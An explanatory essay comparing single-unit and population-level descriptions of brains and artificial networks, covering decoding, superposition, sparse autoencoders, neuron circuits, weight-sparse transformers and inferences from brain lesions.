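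Even a cell that is not tuned to anything can contribute to a coding dimension. Suppose cell A fires at 22 spikes per second for faces and 18 for objects, but its rate also drifts up and down by 10 spikes per second. Cell B doesn't respond to faces or objects, but its rate drifts identically. Subtracting B's rate from A's removes the drift and makes A's small preference for faces easy to see. Real cells share only some of their variation, so the benefit would be smaller.

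Two brain areas can also look alike cell by cell but work differently. Hanks and colleagues recorded from rats as they accumulated evidence for a decision. Average firing over time was almost identical in a posterior area and a frontal one, but posterior activity changed gradually with the evidence, while frontal activity indicated one choice or the other.

These examples are good reasons to study populations, but weaker reasons to think that the population, rather than the cell, is the fundamental unit. Ebitz and Hayden themselves say that a new level of analysis doesn't require abandoning the old one, and that a population result can be worth having even if someone could have predicted it from single cells. That is sensible, but it makes the doctrine a claim about which descriptions help researchers.

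### Does the brain use what a decoder finds?

Population analysis relies heavily on decoders, but an observer may be able to decode information that the brain doesn't use. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' firing rates. At rest, each cell fires at 20 spikes per second. The rates change to 25 and 15 when the animal plans to reach left, and to 15 and 25 when it plans to reach right. A decoder that subtracts one rate from the other can identify the plan perfectly, but the muscle receives a total of 40 spikes per second every time. Neuroscientists call the directions of activity that don't affect a given output its null space. Kaufman and colleagues used this idea to explain how motor cortex can be active during preparation without moving the arm. Some other brain area might still use the difference between the two cells, but we can't tell from the decoder's success whether one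 does.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the false claim, in their view, that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* similarly concludes that decoding from brain scans is not a reliable guide to what information the brain uses, or where. Although Ebitz and Hayden favour population methods, they give the example of value. Researchers can decode from many brain areas how much an animal values an option, but this signal may be a by-product of choosing.

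Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, say that decoding can reveal whether information is in a format that the decoder can exploit. A linear decoder does roughly what a neuron does when it adds up its inputs, so its success suggests that a neuron with the right connections could use the information too. Some information is present in the activity but not in a format that a linear decoder can read. In the exclusive-or example, a linear decoder can read both variables perfectly but can't tell whether they differ.

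Some studies also connect the decoded quantity to behaviour. Cohen and Maunsell found a direction in the activity of visual area V4 that follows a monkey's attention. On single trials, the activity's position along that direction predicted whether the monkey would notice a small change in the picture. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, but activity that predicts behaviour may not cause it, as with the LIP cells that closely followed monkeys' choices.

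The strongest support comes from experiments that change the activity or require the animal to change it. Sadtler and colleagues found that monkeys learn to produce patterns of activity on the existing manifold more easily than patterns outside it. The manifold therefore reflects a real constraint on the brain, not just the experimenter's choice of analysis. When Kopec and colleagues used light to disturb activity in decision-related areas of rats' brains, the effect was larger early in a decision than later, as expected from a population model in which activity gradually settles into a stable state. In cases like these, a population variable can be part of a causal explanation just as a single cell can, because changing it has predictable effects.

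### Monkey neurons described in words

Researchers have also made progress with single neurons. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) asked in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* whether a short English description could capture what a visual neuron responds to. They studied 438 neurons in the macaque's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage.

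The researchers began with a "digital twin" of each neuron, an artificial network trained to predict the neuron's responses to images. They ran 1.2 million photographs through it and picked the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote detailed captions for these photographs and summarised what the captions had in common. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. An image generator then made new pictures from each description. The researchers rotated, resized and shifted these pictures to get the most extreme response, and used the twin to predict the neuron's response. As a control, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

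| Test of the neuron's best picture | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, response in the top 5% | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, response in the top 1% | 84.4% | 0% |
| V1, response in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response in the top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, response in the bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response in the bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

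The last two rows leave out neurons whose responses were too sparse for suppression to be informative. The V1 descriptions mostly mentioned edge angles, fineness of detail and contrast. This is reassuring because Hubel and Wiesel's successors had already established that V1 neurons respond to these features, and the researchers had not told the language model to look for them.

The large gap between the two columns shows that the descriptions contain real information about the neurons, but not that they are complete. Each description came from only 15 of the 60,000 photographs that make up the top 5 per cent of 1.2 million. If a neuron responded strongly to both eyes and brickwork, but the 15 photographs all showed eyes, pictures produced from the description "eyes" would still activate it. The label "dog" would pass the same kind of test for Oikarinen and colleagues' pet unit.

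The researchers also tested the new pictures only on the twins, not on a monkey. They kept only neurons whose twins were reasonably accurate, which was 84 per cent of the recorded V1 neurons and 52 per cent of those in V4. The successfully described V4 neurons are therefore about half of all those recorded there. The rest may be just as easy to describe, or they may be the ones with the most complicated responses. The photographs came from ImageNet, as did much of the image models' training data, so the descriptions may work less well on other kinds of pictures.

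Lad and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated how interpretable single neurons are because they tested too few images to find the ones each neuron responds to best. Testing only a few pictures can hide a visual neuron's clear preference, and it can also make a concept cell seem to respond to fewer things than it does. Lad and colleagues say their results do not resolve the debate between single-neuron and population views. The results don't conflict with Rigotti and colleagues' findings either, because the monkeys in the 2026 study only looked at pictures, so their neurons had no rule or remembered sequence to combine with the visual information.

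### Looking for directions in brain recordings

Combinations of neurons may be even easier to interpret. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared single neurons with directions in the population's activity. To find the directions, they clustered pictures that evoke similar patterns of activity and took each cluster's typical pattern as a direction.

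Klindt and colleagues then measured how easy each neuron or direction was to predict. In their test, the participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate the neuron or direction, then chooses which of two new pictures also does. Human volunteers had done this task for artificial units in an earlier study, but here a program took their place and chose whichever new picture looked more like the original nine.

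One set of recordings covered 449 sites in the monkey temporal lobe and 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. Another covered 159 neurons in a face-selective area and 2,100 pictures of faces. In both, the directions were more predictable than single neurons. Some directions in the first set corresponded to faces, round objects or keyboard keys. The second result is more surprising because Higgins and colleagues had used the same recordings to argue that individual neurons encode separate, meaningful properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues agree that some neurons do, but found that combinations of neurons matched such properties better. They also found that directions were more predictable than single measurements in human brain scans, although each measurement already pools the activity of many neurons.

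Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition, storing more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. The evidence fits that idea, but it also has simpler explanations. A direction that averages over many neurons is less noisy than any one of them, which could make it more predictable even if no features overlap. The clustering method also starts from groups of pictures that evoke similar activity, so if the brain responds similarly to pictures that look alike, the pictures that score highest on a direction will tend to look alike too. When the researchers ran the same analysis on untrained artificial networks, the directions were again easier to interpret than the single units.

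## Should artificial networks be described by their neurons or by directions across them?

Klindt and colleagues found that directions were easier to interpret than single neurons in both brains and artificial networks. A single unit is the simplest kind of direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on every other. Anyone who describes a network unit by unit therefore assumes that its features line up with its units. The features can't all line up with units if the network uses superposition to store more features than it has units.

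### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units but has to carry three features, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1). Each feature gets a direction of length 1, at 120° to the other two:

w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read out a feature, a later unit uses that feature's direction as its weights. When only feature 1 is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero, changes these to 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. The same is true when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present.

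| Features present | Readouts | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features occur together. If two are present, each reads out at half its true strength, and if three are present, they cancel completely, so the layer looks the same as when none is present.

How rare these overlaps must be for storing all three features to be worthwhile depends on the error from storing only two. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two features are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a total squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the layer instead gives two features a unit each and always outputs the average value of the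 third, the average error is p(1 − p). Storing all three is better when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01 its average error is about 65 times smaller, but at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large.

The rectifier is also needed. Without it, the readouts of −0.5 would count as errors whenever a single feature was present, and dropping a feature would be better at any value of p.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

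x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the rectifier. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted some features more than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were zero more often. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature reads out at about 0.31 when only its neighbour is present. A negative constant in b can push this reading below zero, and the rectifier then sets it to zero. Networks without the rectifier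 never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so two features in a real layer of several thousand units can interfere much less than two in the triangle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

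How much a layer can store also depends on the method used to read it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), if a single linear readout must work for every combination of active features, the number of units needed grows almost with the square of the number of active features. With more elaborate methods that exploit sparsity, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network stores and could recover with a rectifier.

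### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Polysemanticity and what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity look alike in recordings, because in both a single unit responds to several things, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two terms as synonyms. But superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity solve almost opposite problems. Superposition fits many features into few units, with some interference between them, whereas mixed selectivity uses many cells to represent a few task variables, so that a simple readout can pick out particular combinations of those variables.

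Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives an example, borrowed from Thorpe, that makes the difference clearer. Suppose a network has to represent objects with one of four colours and one of four shapes. It could do this in at least three ways:

| Code | Units needed | What a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for each coloured shape | 16 | Any set of coloured shapes |
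| One unit for each colour and each shape | 8 | Any colour or shape, but not every set of coloured shapes |
| A different on/off pattern of four units for each coloured shape | 4 | Not even most single colours or shapes |

A later unit reading the 16-unit code could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. This is the exclusive-or problem again, and a linear readout of the eight-unit code can't solve it. A unit that responds only to black circles is an extreme case of nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it responds to a combination of colour and shape. The four-unit code, which Olah calls maximal superposition, uses the fewest units but makes the objects' properties hardest to read.

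To distinguish superposition from nonlinear mixed selectivity, researchers need to record a unit's response to features presented together as well as separately. In superposition, each feature adds its own contribution to the activity, so two features together should produce roughly the sum of their separate effects. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, the response to the combination differs from that sum. A unit's rectifier can also cause such a difference, so in an artificial network researchers should compare the unit's inputs just before the rectifier.

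Researchers can also check how often the things a neuron represents occur together in ordinary inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Sharing a neuron causes little interference because the two features rarely appear in the same text. Mixed selectivity is useful for variables that do occur together, like the two objects that monkeys had to remember on each trial. If the neuron is in superposition and researchers put both features in the same input, each should become harder to read, as in the triangle. If they remove the nonlinear part of mixed selectivity, a linear readout should still find the separate variables but lose some of their combinations.

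Polysemantic units alone are not evidence of superposition. Suppose two units store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features because the features are rotated relative to the units, but the directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read out perfectly. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports, from work by Lecomte and colleagues, that polysemantic units can also arise by chance from a network's random starting weights, even when the network has more neurons than features.

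Shi and colleagues define superposition as features having directions that overlap but still let a single decoder recover each feature to a stated accuracy. This is easy to check in a toy network, where the experimenter chose the features, but harder in a trained language model, because nobody has a list of them. Klindt and colleagues found that directions are easier to interpret than neurons, but this fits a simple rotation of the features relative to the neurons as well as it fits superposition.

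### Why some axes are special

The case for studying single units is much stronger in some parts of a network than in others. In an MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have summed inputs of 1 and −1. A rectifier changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so replacing the units with arbitrary combinations of them would generally change what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

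The residual stream has no built-in axes of this kind, because components write to it and read from it through weights. If someone rotated everything written to the stream and rotated the reading weights to match, every number in the stream would change but the model's outputs would stay the same. So there is no particular reason to expect the 500th number in the stream to mean anything.

This may explain two earlier results that seem to conflict. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in BERT's final layer, the top examples for random directions were as easy to label as those for individual neurons. But the 768 "neurons" they studied were coordinates of BERT's residual stream, so they were comparing one arbitrary set of directions with another. In the AlexNet scene classifier, where a rectifier acts on each unit, removing individual units damaged particular classes more than removing random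 directions did.

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with individual units during training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If there are more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit. Similarly, each neuron in the brain has its own firing threshold, which is a good reason to take single cells seriously but doesn't show that each cell represents only one thing.

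### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

When researchers know which feature they want, they can train a probe to find it. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for many features without naming them in advance. It is a small extra network trained on the activations of the original one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which has an encoder and a decoder:

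z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the original network, and z is a much longer list of feature activations, often 32 times as long. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in the proportions given by z to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

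loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. λ controls the strength of the penalty. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

The triangle shows why this can work. A decoder with the three true directions can reconstruct any single feature with one active entry of size 1, at a penalty of λ. A decoder with directions along the positive and negative axes of the two units can also reconstruct all three features. But it needs two active entries for feature 2, at (−0.5, 0.87), which gives a penalty of 1.37λ, so the penalty favours the true directions.

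The sparsity penalty can also favour false features. If features 1 and 2 usually occur together, their combined activity is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. The autoencoder can represent this activity using both features, with a penalty of 2λ, or using one extra direction for the pair, with a penalty of λ. The solution with the lower penalty adds a feature for the combination, even though the network stores two separate features.

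Researchers have used autoencoders to find many directions with plausible meanings, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology in early work on small transformers. They have since trained autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data contained 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features. When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. One of them found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

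When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, and almost all the features they found were the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. However, TopK's near-perfect result in the easier case shows that autoencoders do not always fail to find them.

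Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They scored features by how well short descriptions predicted when the features were active. With one common autoencoder design, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90. The soft-frozen version also matched or beat the fully trained one at changing one fact in a model's answer while leaving related facts alone.

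These results are less damning than they look, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A direction can turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction perpendicular to the old one. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the experiment, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Results were clearly worse when the researchers froze the decoder completely. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and fact-editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

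Even so, the completely frozen decoder did as well as the trained one in a test of how well a single feature could identify a concept, such as a text's language or topic. Its encoder could still learn, and among 73,728 features, some are likely to match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves.

Another problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many features reappear when training starts from different random values, but a smaller but substantial set does not. More training does not remove the unstable features.

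Some of this instability arises because a few activations in some models are so large that up to 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that each autoencoder training run builds this direction from a different set of features. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. One autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

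Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that appeared in both runs rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. So when two runs find different features, researchers should check for this problem before concluding that the model has no stable ones.

Other criticisms concern how useful autoencoders are. Korznikov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks or failed to generalise, and evidence of feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. Arora and colleagues add that the part of the activations an autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no interpretation, so any explanation built from the autoencoder's features is incomplete.

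### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits, the subsets of components that produce a particular behaviour, can be traced without autoencoders. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 460,000 MLP neurons, and a standard test of subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose the circuit's components using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

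To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. They scored the result as

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each word stands for the model's preference for the correct verb with only those components working normally. If the full model's preference is 4, the preference with everything averaged is 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which should remove most of the preference if the circuit is complete.

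A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two components, so a circuit can contain fewer different neurons than these counts.

The result depends on two choices, the first of which is where Arora and colleagues measured the neurons. Earlier studies had used an MLP block's output, after its second set of weights has mixed the neurons' activations and written the result to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, where the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which is strong evidence that the earlier comparisons were biased against neurons.

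The second choice is how they estimated each neuron's importance. Ablating each neuron in turn would be slow, so researchers estimate its effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's preference is to that neuron. The gradient can change as the activation changes, so a common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two activations. With this method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features.

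Arora and colleagues closed the gap with a method called RelP. It holds some quantities, including attention weights and normalisation factors, fixed at their values for the current sentence. This makes the calculation linear, so it can be done in a single backward pass through the network. The team used this simplified model only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the original model. The circuits found with integrated gradients were therefore larger partly because that method was worse at identifying the important neurons.

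They then looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

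This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can have specific and understandable effects, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. One neuron in an agreement circuit is strongly positive for the English word "it" and strongly negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. English test sentences don't reveal its response to Russian. Superposition would also lead us to expect small neuron circuits on narrow tasks, because most of the features that share a neuron would be absent from the test.

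The comparison with autoencoders also has limits. For Llama, Arora and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders with eight features per dimension, and better ones might give smaller circuits. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to autoencoder features. The researchers also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training a network to be readable

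Researchers can also change the network instead of the way they describe it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to very few places in the residual stream.

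This also gives the residual stream special axes. Rotating the stream would turn the zeros in the surrounding weight matrices into small non-zero numbers, which the training method doesn't allow. A feature spread over many positions in the stream would also need more connections than one kept in a single position.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model equally good at predicting code.

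The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark.

A more impressive case is the circuit that determines whether a model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both kinds of input made the complete model choose wrongly. Predicting new mistakes is a harder test of an explanation than matching behaviour the researchers had already seen.

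Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar capability. Allowing fewer non-zero weights, with the total number of weights fixed, makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Circuits for harder tasks still contained units that did several jobs.

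These sparse models show that a transformer can work with much more readable parts, but not that ordinary transformers work the same way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, adding layers called bridges to translate between their activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The bridges are promising, but two tests on a four-layer model are not much evidence about large ones.

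### Which description to use

Directions are the better choice in the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, because its individual coordinates have no special status. In MLP blocks, researchers should try neurons first, because they are part of the model's computation, need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Given the results of Arora and colleagues, anyone who proposes a new kind of autoencoder for circuits should show that it outperforms MLP neurons measured before the output projection mixes them.

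Directions are still worth looking for when individual neurons don't explain a behaviour. Information can be spread over many units, as sentiment is in several language models, and describing one unit at a time would miss it. Whether neurons or directions work better may also differ between layers of the same model. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found many features in superposition in early layers but dedicated neurons for some high-level features in middle layers.

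A direction from an autoencoder especially needs testing by changing the activations, because the network may not treat it as a single feature.

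## What can be inferred about the brain from damage to one part?

Researchers can change anything in an artificial network, but neuroscientists who study people can rarely choose what to change. They have mostly had to wait for strokes, injuries and operations, then infer what the damaged part did from what the patient can no longer do, as Broca did in 1861. If a patient with damage to part X fails at task A but still manages task B, it seems to follow that the brain needs X for A but not for B.

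### When the harder task fails first

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses the example of a damaged knee to show why losing one ability but keeping another doesn't prove that the damaged part serves only the lost ability. Someone with a damaged knee may be able to walk normally but not run, because running puts more strain on the knee, even though walking needs it too.

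When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies gives several examples of how this pattern can mislead. One, quoted from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words. Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats by 1930. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could lose up to half the cortex and still run a simpler one.

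When two abilities fail together, that is poor evidence too. They may depend on the same part of the brain, or on two neighbouring parts that one injury happened to destroy.

### Double dissociation

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight, but not by touch. Teuber pointed out that sight might simply be more vulnerable to this damage. To rule that out, researchers would need to find damage somewhere else that makes it harder to tell things apart by touch, but not by sight. No patient should show that pattern if sight were just the harder task. Teuber called the two opposite results together a double dissociation.

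In a famous case from memory research, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories after his operation but could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the dominant theory at the time, that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory, because the operation could have damaged long-term memory and spared short-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied K.F., who had a head injury. When K.F. heard two digits, he could recall only the first, but he learned new pairs of words as well as anyone, which Shallice had at first told Warrington was theoretically impossible.

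How much we can learn from a dissociation depends on which theories it contradicts. H.M. and K.F. together form a double dissociation, but only K.F.'s pattern contradicted the theory that there is a single route into long-term memory. Similarly, Chater points out that some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, and that this single dissociation is a serious problem for certain network models.

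Teuber described double dissociation as what was needed for "conclusive proof", which was too strong. Shallice showed that it does not always rule out even the difficulty problem. Suppose one system performs both tasks, and we measure damage to it from 0 to 100. The score on task A falls by one point for each point of damage. The score on task B stays at 100 until damage reaches 50, then falls by four points for each further point.

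| | Damage | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Patient 2 | 70 | 30 | 20 |

Patient 1 does better on task B than on task A, and patient 2 does better on A than on B. This looks like a double dissociation, but patient 1 beats patient 2 on both tasks, as we would expect if patient 2 simply has more damage. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. If patient 1 does better than patient 2 on one task and worse on the other, different amounts of damage to a single system can't explain the result, as long as more damage never improves performance.

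Other explanations remain even then. Both tasks might use the same two parts, with A depending more on one and B more on the other. Or the system might have no separate parts. One patient may be blind at 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another at 15 degrees, but it would be odd to conclude that the brain has a module for each.

Davies concludes that a double dissociation is ordinary evidence, which supports whichever theory explains it best. That is a sensible standard, and it explains why Teuber's original definition, which required the two patients to have damage in different places, was stronger than the one many psychologists later used. They often dropped this condition because they were more interested in how the mind is organised than in where it is located in the brain.

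### Do the undamaged parts carry on as before?

All these inferences assume a patient's brain is a normal brain with something missing. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues it is probably wrong in general. If the parts of the brain constantly influence one another, damage to one will change what the others do.

Suppose one part of the brain stores what animals look like, another stores what they do, and each helps to activate the other. If most of what a person knows about animals is visual, damage to the visual part could leave the other part with too little input to work properly. The patient would then fail questions about what tigers eat, even though the tissue that stores the answer is intact. A researcher who assumed locality would look for damage to a store of knowledge about living things in general.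 Selective loss of such knowledge is one of Farah's three examples, along with difficulty moving visual attention away from something and loss of conscious face recognition. In all three, Farah argues, dropping the locality assumption leads to a more plausible account of the normal brain.

Farah instead treated the brain as a graded, distributed and interactive system, and built network models of it. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) replies that people can give up locality without accepting that knowledge is spread over many units, and that many neuropsychologists had already done so. This is right, because two localist units can influence each other as easily as two distributed patterns can. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) did not dispute the conclusion, but complained that Farah's treatment of locality was not rigorous enough to evaluate.

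Part of the difficulty is that "carry on as before" can mean two things. When another part of a network is damaged, an undamaged unit keeps the same weights, so it would give the same output if it received the same input. But the damage changes its input, so its activity changes too. The locality assumption therefore holds if "as before" means responding to the same input in the same way, but not if it means having the same activity. A network modeller can accept much of Farah's argument without thinking that damage changes the weights of the undamaged units. The title of another reply, *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (Plaut, 1994), identifies the idea of sealed-off modules as the problem instead.

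### A network that reads words

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) analysed a simulated network that pronounces written words by first working out their meaning. The network has no separate parts for concrete words, such as "tart", and abstract ones, such as "tact". Yet damage to it can impair its pronunciation of either kind more than the other.

Plaut and Shallice (1993) built the network and trained it on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter. Its input units represent letters and send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 meaning units, each of which stands for a feature such as "has legs" or "relates to money". The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which pull an inaccurate pattern of meaning towards that of a known word. A second set of layers turns the meaning into sounds. Concrete words have 18.2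 features on average and abstract words have 4.7, which is the only built-in difference between them.

After training, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections from one pathway at a time, with 50 different lesions at each level of damage. These are some of the average results:

| Pathway damaged | Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
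|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate units to meaning | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The first and last rows pass Shallice's stricter test. The network damaged near the letters reads concrete words better than the one with severe clean-up damage, but reads abstract words worse. Two patients show the same pattern. P.W. read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while C.A.V. read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones.

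Plaut and Shallice attribute the result to the number of features in each word's meaning. A concrete word activates many meaning units, so it drives the clean-up units strongly, and they can repair errors that arise earlier. An abstract word activates fewer meaning units, so it gets less clean-up and relies more on the direct route from the letters. Damage to the direct route therefore harms abstract words more, and severe damage to the clean-up route harms concrete words more. In the intact network, the clean-up units were mostly close to fully on or fully off for concrete words but stayed nearer the middle for abstract words, as this explanation predicts.

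Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks that whether this refutes the inference from double dissociation to separate modules depends largely on what "module" means, because the two pathways do different work. One could correctly infer from the lesions that the network contains two parts that matter to different degrees for concrete and abstract words. But it would be wrong to infer, as neuropsychologists have often wanted to, one system for concrete words and another for abstract words, since damage to either pathway impairs both.

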